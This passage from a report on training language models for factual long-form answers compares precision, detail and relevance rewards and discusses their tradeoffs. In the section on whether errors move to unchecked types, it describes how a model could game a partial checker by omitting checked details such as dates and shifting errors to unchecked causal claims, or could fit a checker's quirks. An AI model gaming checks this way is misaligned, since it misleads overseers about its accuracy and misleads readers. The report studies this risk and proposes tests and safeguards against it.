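| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
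| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims, so by this measure answers did not become less informative. Answers lost detail in an earlier stage of training, when the model imitated the most precise of ten sample answers and its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The main side effect of the precision reward was lower relevance. Rewarding detail as well lowered relevance further, because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

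The relevance reward fixed most of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Giving detail more weight brought some of the problem back. It also left 17.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 10.8 under the reward for precision and relevance, so an editor would have more errors to find even though precision was almost the same. Automatic checkers and judges produced all of these measurements, with no human validation.

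Other developers deliberately discourage length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality rewards with a reward for general quality and a penalty for long answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by scoring information density as 1 for an answer with no extra details and 0 for a rich, comprehensive one. That might suit a chatbot answering quick questions, but a publisher of reference articles would want nearly the opposite.

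Counting supported claims also doesn't measure how specific they are. "Ellingsen earned her doctorate in the 1990s" and "Ellingsen earned her doctorate in 1998" each count as one supported claim, but the first is less likely to be wrong and less useful to the reader. A reward based on this count doesn't favor the exact year.

### Whether errors move to unchecked types

A reward based on tiers could also teach a model to leave out the details that are checked. Suppose a developer checks only dates and citations during training, so a false date lowers the reward but a false causal claim does not. The model might learn to drop the year and journal of Ellingsen's study and write that "research led the county to ban winter manure spreading". The measured error rate would fall, but the claim about the cause could still be wrong.

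None of these training studies measured whether errors moved in this way. Chen and colleagues tried to check every verifiable claim and did not break down the results by type. They warn that training against one checker could teach a model to suit that checker's quirks. As a partial safeguard, they used different language models to run the checks in training and in the final test. Both sets of checks followed the VeriScore method, though, so a false claim that VeriScore tends not to extract could go unchecked in both.

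To test the effect of unequal checking directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with checks on every claim type and another with checks on only a few, then have people check all the claims in a sample of answers from each. They would need to report both the number of claims and the error rate for each type, because a model might make no errors about dates only because it has stopped giving them.

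Random checks in the lowest tier, which an editor needs to estimate that tier's error rate, could also reduce the incentive to shift errors there. If a developer checked one causal claim in five and made the penalty for a false one five times as large, the average penalty would be the same as if it checked every causal claim. At one in 50, the penalty would have to be 50 times as large. Most false claims would then go unpunished and a few would dominate the training signal, which could make learning slow or unstable. The idea is plausible, but none of these studies tried it.
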